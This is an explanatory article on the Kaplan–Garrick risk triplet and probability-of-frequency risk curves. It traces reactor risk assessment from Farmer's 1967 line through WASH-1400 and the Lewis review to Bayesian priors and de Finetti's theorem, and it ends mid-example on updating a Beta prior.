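# The Kaplan–Garrick Risk Triplet and Probability-of-Frequency Risk Curves

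## Risk curves before 1981

The Kaplan–Garrick risk triplet is a definition of risk that engineers use for rare and serious accidents. Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that analyzing risk means answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be if it happened. A scenario with its likelihood and consequence makes a triplet, and the risk is the complete set of triplets. An analyst can use this set to draw a risk curve, which gives the frequency of harm at or above each size.

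Reactor engineers began plotting the frequency of accidents against their consequences in the 1960s, before Kaplan and Garrick published their definition of risk in 1981. The best-known American curves, from 1975, started an argument about how well anyone could know such frequencies. Kaplan and Garrick used one of the 1975 curves as their example.

### Frequency and probability

Suppose a standby pump fails to start on 1 attempt in 1,000. That is a frequency because someone could, in principle, start the pump many thousands of times and count the failures. Whether it fails on any one attempt is still a matter of chance, however many starts are counted. Analysts call this variation from trial to trial aleatory uncertainty.

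Now suppose the pump is new and has started 50 times without trouble. Its failure frequency might be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, and the record is reasonably consistent with either. An engineer who has seen similar pumps may think 1 in 1,000 three times as credible as 1 in 100. That judgement is a probability in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, a degree of belief justified by the evidence. It expresses epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge about the pump that further testing would reduce.

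Ordinary speech uses "probability" for both, and so did most of the early reactor literature.

### From fault trees to a risk curve

Severe reactor accidents are too rare for analysts to estimate their frequency by counting them, as they can with pump failures. By 1978 the largest American commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a core melt. That record sets only a loose upper limit on the frequency of melts, because even if they occurred on average once in 100 reactor-years, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 300. For rarer accidents, analysts have to calculate the frequency by combining estimates for the individual failures that would lead to them.

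An event tree starts from one initiating event and traces what could happen next. For example, a hypothetical plant might lose its outside electricity supply once in ten years. Two emergency generators should then start, and the tree branches on whether at least one does. If both fail, it branches again on whether the crew restores power before the fuel overheats. If both generators fail in 1 of every 1,000 such losses, and the crew is then too late 1 time in 10, the scenario ending in fuel damage has a frequency of 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.00001 per year.

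The figure of 1 in 1,000 would come from a fault tree, which starts from a failure and works backward to its causes through "and" and "or" gates. If each generator fails on 1 start in 100, and the failures are independent, an "and" gate multiplies the two probabilities, so both fail on 1 occasion in 10,000. But the two machines may share a batch of bad fuel or the same maintenance mistake. If a common cause like this disables both on 9 occasions in 10,000, an "or" gate adds that probability to the first, which gives 1 in 1,000. The common cause then accounts for nine tenths of the total, and its probability is often the one estimated from the least data.

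Once each scenario has a frequency and a consequence, the risk curve takes only addition. The analyst lists the scenarios in order of severity and adds up the frequencies from the bottom of the list. Three invented scenarios are enough to show it:

| Scenario | Deaths | Frequency per year | Frequency per year of this many deaths or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 × 10⁻² | 1.11 × 10⁻² |
| B | 100 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
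| C | 1,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Only scenarios B and C kill 100 people or more, so the frequency of such an accident is 10⁻³ plus 10⁻⁴, or about once in 900 years. The points in the last column form a staircase that drops after 10 deaths and again after 100. Each scenario on such a list is really a category (a "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes), so Kaplan and Garrick treat the staircase as an approximation and draw a smooth curve through it.

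A risk curve never rises from left to right. Every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 10, so the frequency of the larger harm cannot exceed that of the smaller. Both axes are normally logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios. On ordinary axes, scenario C would be a hundred times closer to the horizontal axis than scenario A, too close to see. Logarithmic axes also matter for the events of 1978 because multiplying a frequency by five moves its point up by the same distance anywhere on the chart.

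### Farmer's line, 1967

Early reactor regulation did not use risk curves. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated American reactors, asked designers to plan for accidents that engineers judged "credible", such as a loss of outside power, but not for those they judged incredible, such as a meteor strike. Its 1957 report WASH-740 estimated alarming consequences for a very large accident but gave no realistic frequency for one. Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400*, a history published by the American nuclear regulator, that some experts refused to give a number because they feared it would lend credence to the idea that one existed.

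A 1965 update estimated worse consequences because reactors had grown. The AEC then hired a contractor to estimate how often such an accident would happen, and the answers ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ a year. The lower figure would mean one accident in about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The AEC did not publish the update. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes the probability estimates of those years as wildly inconsistent. Engineers mostly reserved fault trees for comparing designs, where an error common to both matters less.

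F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, thought regulation by lists of credible accidents was arbitrary. In 1967 he proposed instead to analyse "a spectrum of events with associated probabilities and associated consequences", as quoted by the American Nuclear Society. His chart plotted the probability of an accident against its release of iodine-131, a radioactive isotope. To guide decisions on design and siting, he drew a limit line, the forerunner of modern acceptance lines, under which larger releases had to be less probable.

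Farmer's line was usually applied to single accident sequences, although it looks like a risk curve and people have often taken it for one. Each sequence is a point that has to fall below the line. Suppose the line allows a certain release once in 1,000 years, and a plant has ten different sequences that each lead to that release once in 1,100 years. All ten pass, yet the plant would produce the release about once in 110 years. Cox and Baybutt (1982), in *Limit Lines for Risk*, objected to Farmer's line for this reason, as they thought it could not account for overall risk. They preferred a limit on the cumulative curve, which would add the frequencies of the ten sequences together.

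Specialists disagreed about whether Farmer's line was a boundary or a probability density. Beninson and Lindell, in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, warned against confusing boundary curves of Farmer's type with probability densities, whose height gives a probability only when multiplied by a range of consequences. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) argued that Farmer's lines are densities, and that one can therefore calculate the overall risk they represent. The distinction matters because a point on the chart represents a single accident sequence if the line is a boundary, but all the sequences within a small range of consequences if it is a density. A cumulative curve avoids this ambiguity because its height at 100 deaths is the frequency of 100 deaths or more, however finely the analyst has divided the scenarios.

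### The Reactor Safety Study, 1975

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished update of WASH-740. The AEC refused but agreed to do a new study, and in 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering, to lead it. The study took three years and cost about four million dollars. By then Congress had abolished the AEC and given its regulatory duties to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), generally known as WASH-1400, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear power. A PRA estimates accident risk from modelled scenarios, their frequencies and their consequences.

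Its Executive Summary plotted the frequency of accidents against the number of people they would kill. One line showed the 100 reactors that the study expected to be running by about 1980. Others showed air crashes, dam failures, fires, explosions and releases of toxic chemicals. A companion chart covered earthquakes, hurricanes and other natural events. The reactor line lay far below nearly all of the others. According to the summary, non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people than the reactors were. It estimated a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles.

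Two features of the chart favoured the reactors. First, the reactor line counted only deaths soon after the accident, on the ground that there were no comparable data on later deaths from the other hazards, so it left out cancers that would appear years afterward. Second, each hazard appeared as a single line, with the uncertainty given in a note beneath, and the range for the frequency of reactor accidents, which had been calculated from fault trees, was narrower than the range for the worst disasters on record. For the reactor line, the note gave factors of 1/4 and 4 on the size of the consequences and 1/5 and 5 on "probabilities", although the caption called the same quantity a frequency. For the largest recorded air crashes, dam failures and similar disasters, the factors on probability were 1/20 and 5.

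### The Lewis committee, 1978

Congressman Morris Udall held hearings on the study in 1977 and wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with misgivings, especially about the Executive Summary. The Commission appointed a review group of critics and defenders of the study, led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method of event trees and fault trees sound and urged the Commission to use it more. They were much less happy with the numbers. They could not tell whether the study's frequency for a core melt was too high or too low, because it contained errors in both directions. The study did not account for operators improvising to prevent an accident, which made the estimate too high, and it dealt inadequately with common-cause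 failures, which probably made it too low. They were certain, though, that the study had understated its error bands, but wrote, "We cannot say by how much," and said only that the factor of 5 was too small.

Their worst example concerns control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when inserted. The study estimated the chance that three adjacent rods in a boiling-water reactor all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the three fail independently, the chance is 10⁻⁴ cubed, or 10⁻¹². If one in every hundred single-rod failures also involves the other two rods, the chance is 10⁻⁶. The study took these as lower and upper bounds and reported their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is 10⁻⁹. Lewis and colleagues saw no justification for this choice. An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher. The rest of the calculation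 also left out the wide gap between the bounds.

Operating experience offered a partial check on this. One test had found the whole shutdown system of a boiling-water reactor in Germany out of order, the only such case in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would go undiscovered for two weeks on average, which gives a failure probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ each time the reactor needs the system. That is four or five times the study's estimate. An error of that size is embarrassing but far smaller than the several hundredfold error the arithmetic would have allowed, and a single event is weak evidence either way.

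The team also left some sources of uncertainty out of its results. It had examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 100 without widening the uncertainty, although many plants in 1975 lacked an automatic pump trip that cut one important frequency tenfold in the boiling-water reactor it had studied. Nor had it carried the uncertainty about the effects of radiation on the body through to its final results. Experts' estimates of the dose that would kill half the people exposed, given careful medical care, ranged from about 400 to 600 rads, and that range alone could double or halve the number of deaths. Lewis and colleagues did, however, defend the use of expert judgement where data ran out, noting that racetrack odds are also opinions and turn out remarkably accurate over the long run. They also thought that fitting nearly all the data to log-normal distributions (bell-shaped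 curves on a logarithmic scale) was unlikely to mislead by more than a factor of two or three.

Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that his group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it had "greatly understated the uncertainty". He thought Rasmussen agreed. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary". Bartel reports that the commission also warned against uncritical use of the study's absolute values but still credited the work with important insights.

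The committee's complaint was about epistemic uncertainty, which concerns whether the risk curve is in the right place. A single curve cannot show this, however well it is drawn. It displays aleatory uncertainty, which is how often chance will produce an accident of each size, given the frequencies. Printing a single uncertainty factor under the curve helps little, because the error can vary along the curve. If the frequency of scenario C in the table above is really 10⁻³ a year instead of 10⁻⁴, the curve rises tenfold at 1,000 deaths but by only about 8% at 10 deaths, where scenario A supplies nearly all the total. If instead the lethal dose is lower than the analyst thought and every scenario kills twice as many people, the frequencies stay the same and the whole curve moves to the right. Each assumption about these unknown quantities produces a different complete curve, with its own shape.

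Lewis and colleagues advised analysts who lack data to state bounds instead of a single number and to carry those bounds through every later stage of the calculation. Doing so would have kept the gap between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶ visible. But a regulator cannot tell from a pair of bounds whether the true value is more likely to lie near the top or the bottom, which was the question in the control rod case. Three years later, Kaplan and Garrick addressed this by keeping the whole family of possible curves and attaching a probability to each.

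## The triplet and the family of curves, 1981

Kaplan and Garrick, both engineering consultants, published their definition of risk in the first issue of *Risk Analysis*, the journal of the new Society for Risk Analysis. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) recalled that the Society appointed a committee to define "risk", which gave up after four years and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it clearly. In *Three influential risk foundation papers from the 80s and 90s*, Aven (2020) counted the 1981 paper among the most influential works in the field, at least for engineers, but questioned how far it still represents the state of the art.

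### The set of triplets

The paper begins by distinguishing risk from uncertainty and hazard. An heir who does not know whether a legacy will come to one million dollars or two is uncertain but faces no risk, because neither outcome is a loss. A hazard is a source of danger, such as the ocean, and the risk it poses depends on the safeguards. An ocean crossing is very risky in a rowboat but not in a liner. Knowledge is also a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is less likely to hit it.

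An analyst then answers the paper's three questions for a proposed course of action. Each answer is one row of a table, with a scenario sᵢ, its likelihood pᵢ and its damage xᵢ. The risk R is the whole table:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The curly brackets mean "the set of". Without the likelihoods, the same table describes only the hazard. Kaplan and Garrick added a row for "other" scenarios, the ones nobody has thought of, to make the list logically complete.

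When damage has more than one dimension, the risk curve becomes a surface. For a train carrying spent nuclear fuel, Kaplan and Garrick tabulated the probability that at least a given number of people would receive at least a given dose of radiation. That probability is the height of the surface at each combination of people and dose. The probability that anyone would receive at least the smallest dose in the table was about 12 in a million per shipment. The probability that 1,000 or more people would receive at least a thousand times that dose was 2.6 in a million.

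Kaplan later added a scenario to the list, s₀, in which everything goes as planned. He advised analysts to write it down first because every other scenario is a departure from it. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) objects that the 1981 definition is too vague for probability calculations because nothing in it makes the likelihoods add up to one. Including s₀ helps with this objection. If the list includes s₀ and the "other" row, and the categories do not overlap, exactly one scenario happens on each trial, so the probabilities add up to one. Frequencies per year need not add up to one, since a pump can fail three times in a year. However, the 1981 paper does not spell out this reasoning.

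### Probability times consequence

Many engineers define risk as probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading, and the three invented scenarios used earlier show why. Scenario A kills 10 people once in 100 years, B kills 100 once in 1,000 years, and C kills 1,000 once in 10,000 years. All three average 0.1 deaths a year, so the definition treats them as equal risks, although a town could recover from A many times and might never recover from C.

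Adding the three products gives 0.3 deaths a year, which is the area under the risk curve. A factory where one worker died every 40 months, and where no worse accident was possible, would have the same total. Kaplan and Garrick therefore preferred to call risk "probability *and* consequence". They thought communicating a risk took at least a whole curve, not a single number.

Someone who thinks a death is equally bad whether it happens alone or with 999 others has good reason to multiply probability by consequence and rank plants by expected deaths. But that ranking depends on a judgement about how to value outcomes, and people who value them differently need the full list or curve to apply their own. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) cites the triplet as the root of engineering risk but still calculates the risk of each scenario as its probability times its consequence.

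By 1997 Kaplan thought that even a curve held too little information to define risk, and that only the set of triplets always held enough. A curve doesn't show what the scenarios are. Two plants could have identical curves, one because of earthquakes and the other because of a badly designed valve, and their owners would need the lists of scenarios to know what to fix.

### From likelihood to frequency

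The likelihoods in the first table are probabilities, meaning degrees of belief. Kaplan and Garrick set the scale using a lottery basket holding coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. They used "probability 0.632" to mean the confidence a blindfolded person has that the coupon they are about to draw will be numbered 632 or lower. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning tomorrow has the same confidence that it will win.

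Kaplan and Garrick noticed that whenever an analyst presents a risk curve, somebody asks how confident the analyst is in it. If the curve already expresses the analyst's confidence, this is an awkward question about confidence in a state of confidence. They still saw a valid thought behind it, and gave the Lewis committee's criticism of the *Reactor Safety Study* as an example. To address it, they changed what the curve represents.

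If someone could repeat the proposed course of action many times, for instance by running a plant for millions of years, they could measure how often each scenario occurs. This is the scenario's frequency, φᵢ. Adding up the frequencies, starting from the most severe scenario, would give an experimentally measured risk curve. Nobody has done this experiment, so nobody knows the curve, but the question about confidence now makes sense because it concerns the result of an experiment, as it does with the coupon.

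Kaplan and Garrick expressed this uncertainty as a probability distribution over the possible curves. They called this the "level 2" definition of risk, and the earlier set, with a single likelihood for each scenario, "level 1". As a set of triplets, level 2 is:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), xᵢ)}

Here pᵢ(φᵢ) is a probability density, which gives the relative credibility of each possible frequency for scenario i. If the damage is also uncertain, it gets a density of its own:

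R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), pᵢ(xᵢ))}

The most general version uses a joint density pᵢ(φᵢ, xᵢ), which allows the uncertainties in frequency and damage to be related. For example, if the building around a reactor is weaker than its designers thought, large releases may be both more frequent and more harmful.

### A family of two curves

Suppose an analyst gives probability 0.9 to the stated frequencies of A, B and C, and probability 0.1 to the possibility that all three are ten times higher. This could happen if they all depend on the same doubtful estimate of common-cause failures. The family then has two curves:

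| Deaths | Frequency per year of this many or more, lower curve (probability 0.9) | Upper curve (probability 0.1) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 × 10⁻² | 1.11 × 10⁻¹ | 2.11 × 10⁻² |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 2.09 × 10⁻³ |
| 1,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

On logarithmic axes these are two staircases of the same shape, with the upper one a factor of ten above the lower one everywhere. Both end at 1,000 deaths, the largest loss on the list. The mean curve runs between them, at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times the lower curve. The upper curve contributes more than half of this, although the analyst gives it only one chance in ten of being right.

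The mean curve is not one of the possible results of the thought experiment. In this example, an accident that kills 1,000 people happens on average either once in 10,000 years or once in 1,000 years. The mean frequency of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ per year is about once in 5,300 years, and the analyst is sure that this is not the long-run frequency.

Kaplan and Garrick claimed that this mean is the level 1 curve, so that moving to level 2 loses nothing. They explained the idea with a coin. Someone who is unsure how often it lands heads can give a probability to each possible frequency, and the probability of heads on the next toss is the average of those frequencies, weighted by their probabilities. Similarly, the chance of an accident killing 1,000 people next year is about 10⁻⁴ if the lower curve is right and 10⁻³ if the upper one is. The weighted average is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, a degree of belief about a single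 year, which is what a level 1 likelihood should be. (A frequency per year and a probability for one year are nearly equal when both are small.)

This works for one trial, but over many trials the mean alone can give the wrong answer. Suppose 100 plants of this design run for ten years, and the same curve applies to all of them. An analyst who kept only the mean would calculate a 1.6% chance of two or more accidents that each kill 1,000 people. The full family of curves gives 3.1%, because if the upper curve is right, one accident is likely to be followed by others. The first accident would also raise the probability of the upper curve from 0.1 to about 0.53, a revision that an analyst with only the mean curve could not make.

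### Adding uncertain frequencies

When each frequency has a probability distribution, the analyst has to add distributions instead of numbers, and the appendix to the 1981 paper explains how. With the scenarios in order of increasing damage, let Φᵢ be the frequency of damage xᵢ or worse. Then:

Φᵢ = φᵢ + Φᵢ₊₁

The analyst starts with the worst scenario and works up the list. If scenario i's frequency is independent of the total for the worse scenarios, the density of the new total is a convolution:

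Πᵢ(Φ) = ∫ pᵢ(φ) Πᵢ₊₁(Φ − φ) dφ

The integral takes every way of splitting a total Φ into φ from scenario i and Φ − φ from the worse scenarios, multiplies the probabilities of the two parts, and adds up the products. Kaplan (1981), in *On The Method of Discrete Probability Distributions in Risk and Reliability Calculations*, proposed doing such calculations numerically, replacing each smooth density with a short list of values and their probabilities.

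B and C are enough to show the method. Each has probability 0.9 of its stated frequency and 0.1 of a frequency ten times higher, so there are four combinations for the frequency of 100 deaths or more:

| B | C | Frequency per year of 100 deaths or more | Probability if independent | Probability if the error is shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | As stated | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| As stated | Ten times higher | 2 × 10⁻³ | 0.09 | 0 |
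| Ten times higher | As stated | 1.01 × 10⁻² | 0.09 | 0 |
| Ten times higher | Ten times higher | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The mean is 2.09 × 10⁻³ in both cases, but the highest frequency is ten times more probable when the error is shared. If the frequencies are dependent, the analyst has to replace pᵢ(φ) in the integral with pᵢ(φ | Φ − φ), the density for scenario i given that the frequencies of the worse scenarios total Φ − φ.

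Dependence between errors matters more on a long list. Suppose 100 scenarios are stated to be equally frequent, and each has a one in ten chance of being ten times more frequent than stated. If the errors are independent, about ten of the estimates will be too low, and the true total will very probably be between 1.4 and 2.4 times the stated total. If a single shared error affects all of them, the true total will be either the stated total or ten times that. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will get the mean right but understate the uncertainty. This is an easy mistake in a reactor study, where analysts estimate the failure rates of many valves of the same model from the same records.

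The notation {(sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), xᵢ)} does not distinguish the two cases, because B and C have the same individual densities in both. *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2015) avoids this problem by attaching each probability in the definition to a complete set of scenario frequencies, which determines a complete risk curve. In the shared-error example there are two such sets, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

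When a scenario's damage is uncertain, the appendix uses the probability that the damage is greater than x, for each level of damage x. The scenario contributes its frequency to the total with that probability, and otherwise contributes zero. Suppose scenario C happens once in 10,000 years and could kill either 500 people or 2,000, with equal probability. If the uncertainty is about the lethal dose of radiation, the same answer applies to every accident, so the frequency of killing more than 1,000 people is either zero or 10⁻⁴ per year. The appendix's rule describes this case. If the number of deaths depends on the wind, however, about half of all such accidents will kill 2,000 people, and the frequency is 5 × 10⁻⁵ with no uncertainty. An analyst should then split C into two scenarios. The mean is 5 × 10⁻⁵ in both cases, so the mean curve cannot show whether the analyst chose the right treatment.

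### Kaplan's three formats

In 1997, Kaplan sorted the ways of expressing likelihood into three formats, using a drug or poison given to laboratory animals as one illustration. A frequency comes from dosing a group of animals and counting how many fall ill. A probability is a researcher's degree of confidence, before dosing a single animal, that it will fall ill. The third format, which Kaplan called "probability of frequency", gives a probability to each possible fraction of a whole population that will fall ill, before the population is dosed. He thought this format the most general and by far the most useful.

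Borgonovo and colleagues showed how the probability-of-frequency format includes the other two. Putting all the probability on one set of frequencies gives the frequency format, and averaging over the sets gives the probability format. Each format also has a counterpart in the theory of rational choice. The frequency format matches John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice with known chances, and the probability format matches Leonard Savage's theory, in which the chances are the chooser's own degrees of belief.

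When to use each format is less clear, because the choice depends partly on what the analyst is willing to treat as a repetition. Kaplan gave a mission to Mars as an example of a "one shot" event that calls for a plain probability. But he allowed the probability of frequency format wherever an analyst can imagine repeating the situation, and an analyst could imagine flying the same mission a thousand times.

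### Acceptable risk

Kaplan and Garrick thought that "What is the acceptable risk?" was the wrong question. Their lesser objection was that it assumes one can always rank risks by size. If one design has more small accidents and another has more large ones, their risk curves cross, and neither is simply the bigger risk. A utility function, which gives each level of damage a value, can reduce each curve to one number, but this loses a great deal of information. They suggested that it might be better to compare the two families of curves side by side and ask whether the safer design is worth its extra cost.

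Kaplan and Garrick's main objection was that no risk is acceptable on its own. A rational person takes a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and should refuse it if the same benefits are available with less risk or if a small expense would reduce the risk. A much larger risk may be acceptable if it brings enough extra benefit. The acceptable risk is therefore the one that comes with the best available option.

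Borgonovo and colleagues use an example of R. A. Howard's that expresses this as a formula. A licensed plant brings society a benefit a, but an accident would cost c. Without the plant, society gets a benefit b from the alternative. If p is the probability of an accident, licensing is better on average when a − pc > b, or p < (a − b)/c. Suppose the plant is worth $100 million a year, the alternative is worth $98 million, and an accident would cost $10 billion. The limit on p is then 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, and a plant with an accident probability of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ just passes. If the alternative improves to $99 million, the limit falls to 10⁻⁴ and the same plant fails.

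This calculation uses only the mean. So does Kaplan and Garrick's method for reducing a whole family of curves to one number, which was to calculate the expected utility of each curve and average the results. Because that operation is linear, it gives the same answer as using the mean curve alone, so the family adds nothing beyond the mean curve for a single decision made this way.

The family does matter to people who dislike epistemic uncertainty more than ordinary chance. Borgonovo and colleagues describe decision rules for them. At the extreme, a person judges each option by the least favourable model they consider possible, however improbable. In the licensing example, if the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the accident probability is 10⁻⁴ with probability 0.9 and 10⁻³ with probability 0.1, that person uses 10⁻³ and refuses the plant. Someone who uses the mean, 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, accepts it. Less extreme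 rules fall in between. Two people can therefore agree about the family, the costs and the alternatives but disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

Kaplan later criticized regulators for setting "speed limits", such as a maximum concentration of a chemical, without analysing the decision behind them. He thought they should ask which option is best. This advice suits a government choosing between energy sources better than a nuclear regulator, who usually has a single application to decide and cannot order alternatives such as cleaner drinking water. The people living near a plant may bear most of the risk while others get most of the benefit, so the option with the best overall result can still be unfair to them. Kaplan acknowledged that different parties would value the outcomes differently, and said that regulators had to represent the community as a whole.

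### Would two observers draw the same family?

Kaplan and Garrick describe a case from Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching in was perfectly safe, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. Kaplan and Garrick concluded that risk is relative to the observer, and that what people call "absolute risk" always turns out to be somebody else's perceived risk. But they thought the differences came only from information, and claimed that two rational observers with exactly the same evidence must arrive at the same family of curves.

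They took this principle from the physicist E. T. Jaynes and applied it using Bayes' theorem. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes their beliefs before seeing a piece of evidence. They multiply the prior for each possible frequency by the probability of seeing the evidence if that frequency were correct, then rescale the results to add up to one. To estimate how often a plant's turbine shuts down, for example, Kaplan and Garrick would base the prior on engineering knowledge and the experience of similar plants, then update it with the plant's own record.

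Bayes' theorem specifies how to revise a prior, but not which prior to start with. By 1978, American operators had accumulated roughly 300 reactor-years without a core melt. Two analysts who had only this record, and agreed that the true frequency was between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻² a year, could apply the theorem correctly and still reach different results. One might start by treating all frequencies in that range as equally likely. Updating on the record would then give a mean frequency of 2.8 × 10⁻³ a year and a 73% probability that melts happen more than once in 1,000 years. The other might treat all orders of magnitude as equally likely, so that the range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ gets as much probability as the range from 10⁻³ to 10⁻². The same record would then give a mean of 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ and a probability of 12%.

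Kaplan defined logical thinking as thinking that conforms to Bayes' theorem. Both analysts meet that standard, yet they disagree by a factor of nearly seven. Defending the claim would require a rule that picks out the right prior for a given state of knowledge. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, had described the arbitrariness of priors as an old problem that still needed a solution. He offered his principle of maximum entropy, which chooses the least committed distribution consistent with what one knows, as only one step towards a solution. Norton (2006), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, argued that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. One of his arguments is that merely redescribing a problem should not change one's ignorance. Replacing a frequency with its logarithm is such a redescription, and it accounts for the whole disagreement between the two analysts.

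A defender could reply that engineers know a great deal about pumps, pipes and operators before they consider the record of core melts. Kaplan had a procedure for pooling such knowledge. He advised analysts to ask experts only for their evidence, never for their opinions. The group would write down what had happened, separate from anyone's interpretation, until it had a "consensus body of evidence", and would then apply Bayes' theorem to each item. This should remove disagreements that arise because one person knows more, like the one about the mailbox. The group would still have to decide how much the record of a somewhat different plant should count, and the 1981 method leaves the analyst to decide which plants are "similar".

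The list of scenarios for the same problem can also differ depending on the method used to find them, as Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) acknowledged in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*. If two analysts have only divided the same accidents into different categories, the frequencies still add up to the same curve, but the curves will differ if each analyst has missed something the other found.

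The claim is closest to true when there is plenty of data. If a turbine has shut down ten times in five years, the same two kinds of prior, spread over a wide range, give means of about 2.2 and 2.0 shutdowns a year, a difference few people would care about. For accidents that have never happened, the result still depends heavily on the prior. Later definitions of risk therefore often include the analyst's knowledge explicitly. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026), which deals with collision avoidance for autonomous ships, describes risk with four elements: hazardous events, levels of severity, probabilities, and the background knowledge behind those probabilities. Two analysts who reach different curves can then at least find the assumption they disagree on, because that knowledge is written down.

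## What a probability of a frequency means

Some theorists think Kaplan and Garrick's probability of a frequency is a confused idea. If a probability is a degree of belief, then a probability of a probability would be a degree of belief about one's own belief, and it is odd to be unsure of what one believes. The idea also seems to start a regress, because someone could ask how confident the analyst is in the second probability, and then in a third.

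Lee Abramson criticized the definition in 1981, and Kaplan and Garrick replied in the journal *Risk Analysis* the same year with *Some Misconceptions About Misconceptions*. The wider dispute was still going in 1996, when Mosleh and Bier tried in *Uncertainty About Probability* to reconcile such second-order uncertainty with the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. They counted the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti among the well-known theorists who rejected second-order uncertainty.

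Kaplan and Garrick treat the inner quantity as the result of an experiment. This works well for a coin that someone is about to toss 10,000 times, but less well for a reactor accident, where nobody will ever run the experiment. De Finetti proved the theorem that helps most here. It shows how to derive a distribution over frequencies from an analyst's beliefs about observable events.

### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

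The theorem depends on a judgement called exchangeability. Suppose an engineer is about to test an emergency generator three times and expects at most one failure. If she thinks the failure is equally likely to come first, second or third, and would say the same about the order of any longer record, she judges the tests exchangeable. An engineer who thought the generator was wearing out would expect failures to come late, and would not. Lindley (2000), in *The philosophy of statistics*, gave exchangeability a central role while arguing that all probabilities are personal, and on that view the judgement belongs to the engineer and is not a property of the generator. (Kaplan and Garrick modelled their lottery basket on an earlier book of his.)

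Exchangeable tests need not be independent. If the engineer is unsure how reliable the generator is, a failure on the first test should make her expect more failures, even though she has no view about the order in which they will come.

De Finetti's theorem says that if an infinite series of yes/no trials is exchangeable, there is a distribution p(φ) such that the probability of any particular sequence with r failures in n trials is:

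∫ φʳ (1 − φ)ⁿ⁻ʳ p(φ) dφ

The integral, taken from 0 to 1, is the probability the engineer would get by supposing that a failure frequency φ is drawn from the distribution p(φ) and that each test then fails independently with probability φ. Her beliefs about sequences of tests are enough to determine p(φ), even if she has never thought about φ. She expects the proportion of failures in the record to settle down to some value, and φ is that value.

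We can see why this is true by comparing the tests to draws from an urn. If r of n exchangeable tests will fail, every order of the results is equally probable, so the tests behave like draws without replacement from an urn of r black balls and n − r white ones. The engineer does not know r, so she assigns a probability to each possible value. When n is very large, removing a few balls hardly changes the mixture, so the draws are practically independent, and the proportion r/n corresponds to φ.

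A probability of a frequency is therefore meaningful as a compact way of stating beliefs about a long series of tests. *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, a National Academies Press report, describes de Finetti as connecting chance with personal probability in this way, so that a probability becomes a two-sided bet about an unknown chance. The theorem shows that the engineer's beliefs have the same form as those of someone who thinks the generator has a physical tendency to fail, but it doesn't establish that the generator has one.

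This also ends the regress of probabilities about probabilities. An analyst who is unsure which of two distributions for φ to use can give each a probability and take the weighted average. Under the average, every sequence of test results has the same probability as under the two weighted distributions, so the extra layer changes no prediction about this generator. A third layer is useful only when another quantity is uncertain. Kaplan and Garrick describe one such case, a "population variability curve" that shows how the frequency of turbine shutdowns differs from plant to plant. The analyst estimates that curve from the records of many plants, then uses it as the prior for a particular one.

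### One failure in 100 tests

Suppose the generator has now failed once in 100 tests, and the engineer's prior was a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution. Beta distributions cover the numbers from 0 to 1 and have two parameters, which act like counts of failures and successes. This prior therefore has the weight of one test, split evenly between failure and success. To update it, she adds the 1 failure to the first parameter and the 99 successes to the second, which gives Beta(1.5, 99.5).

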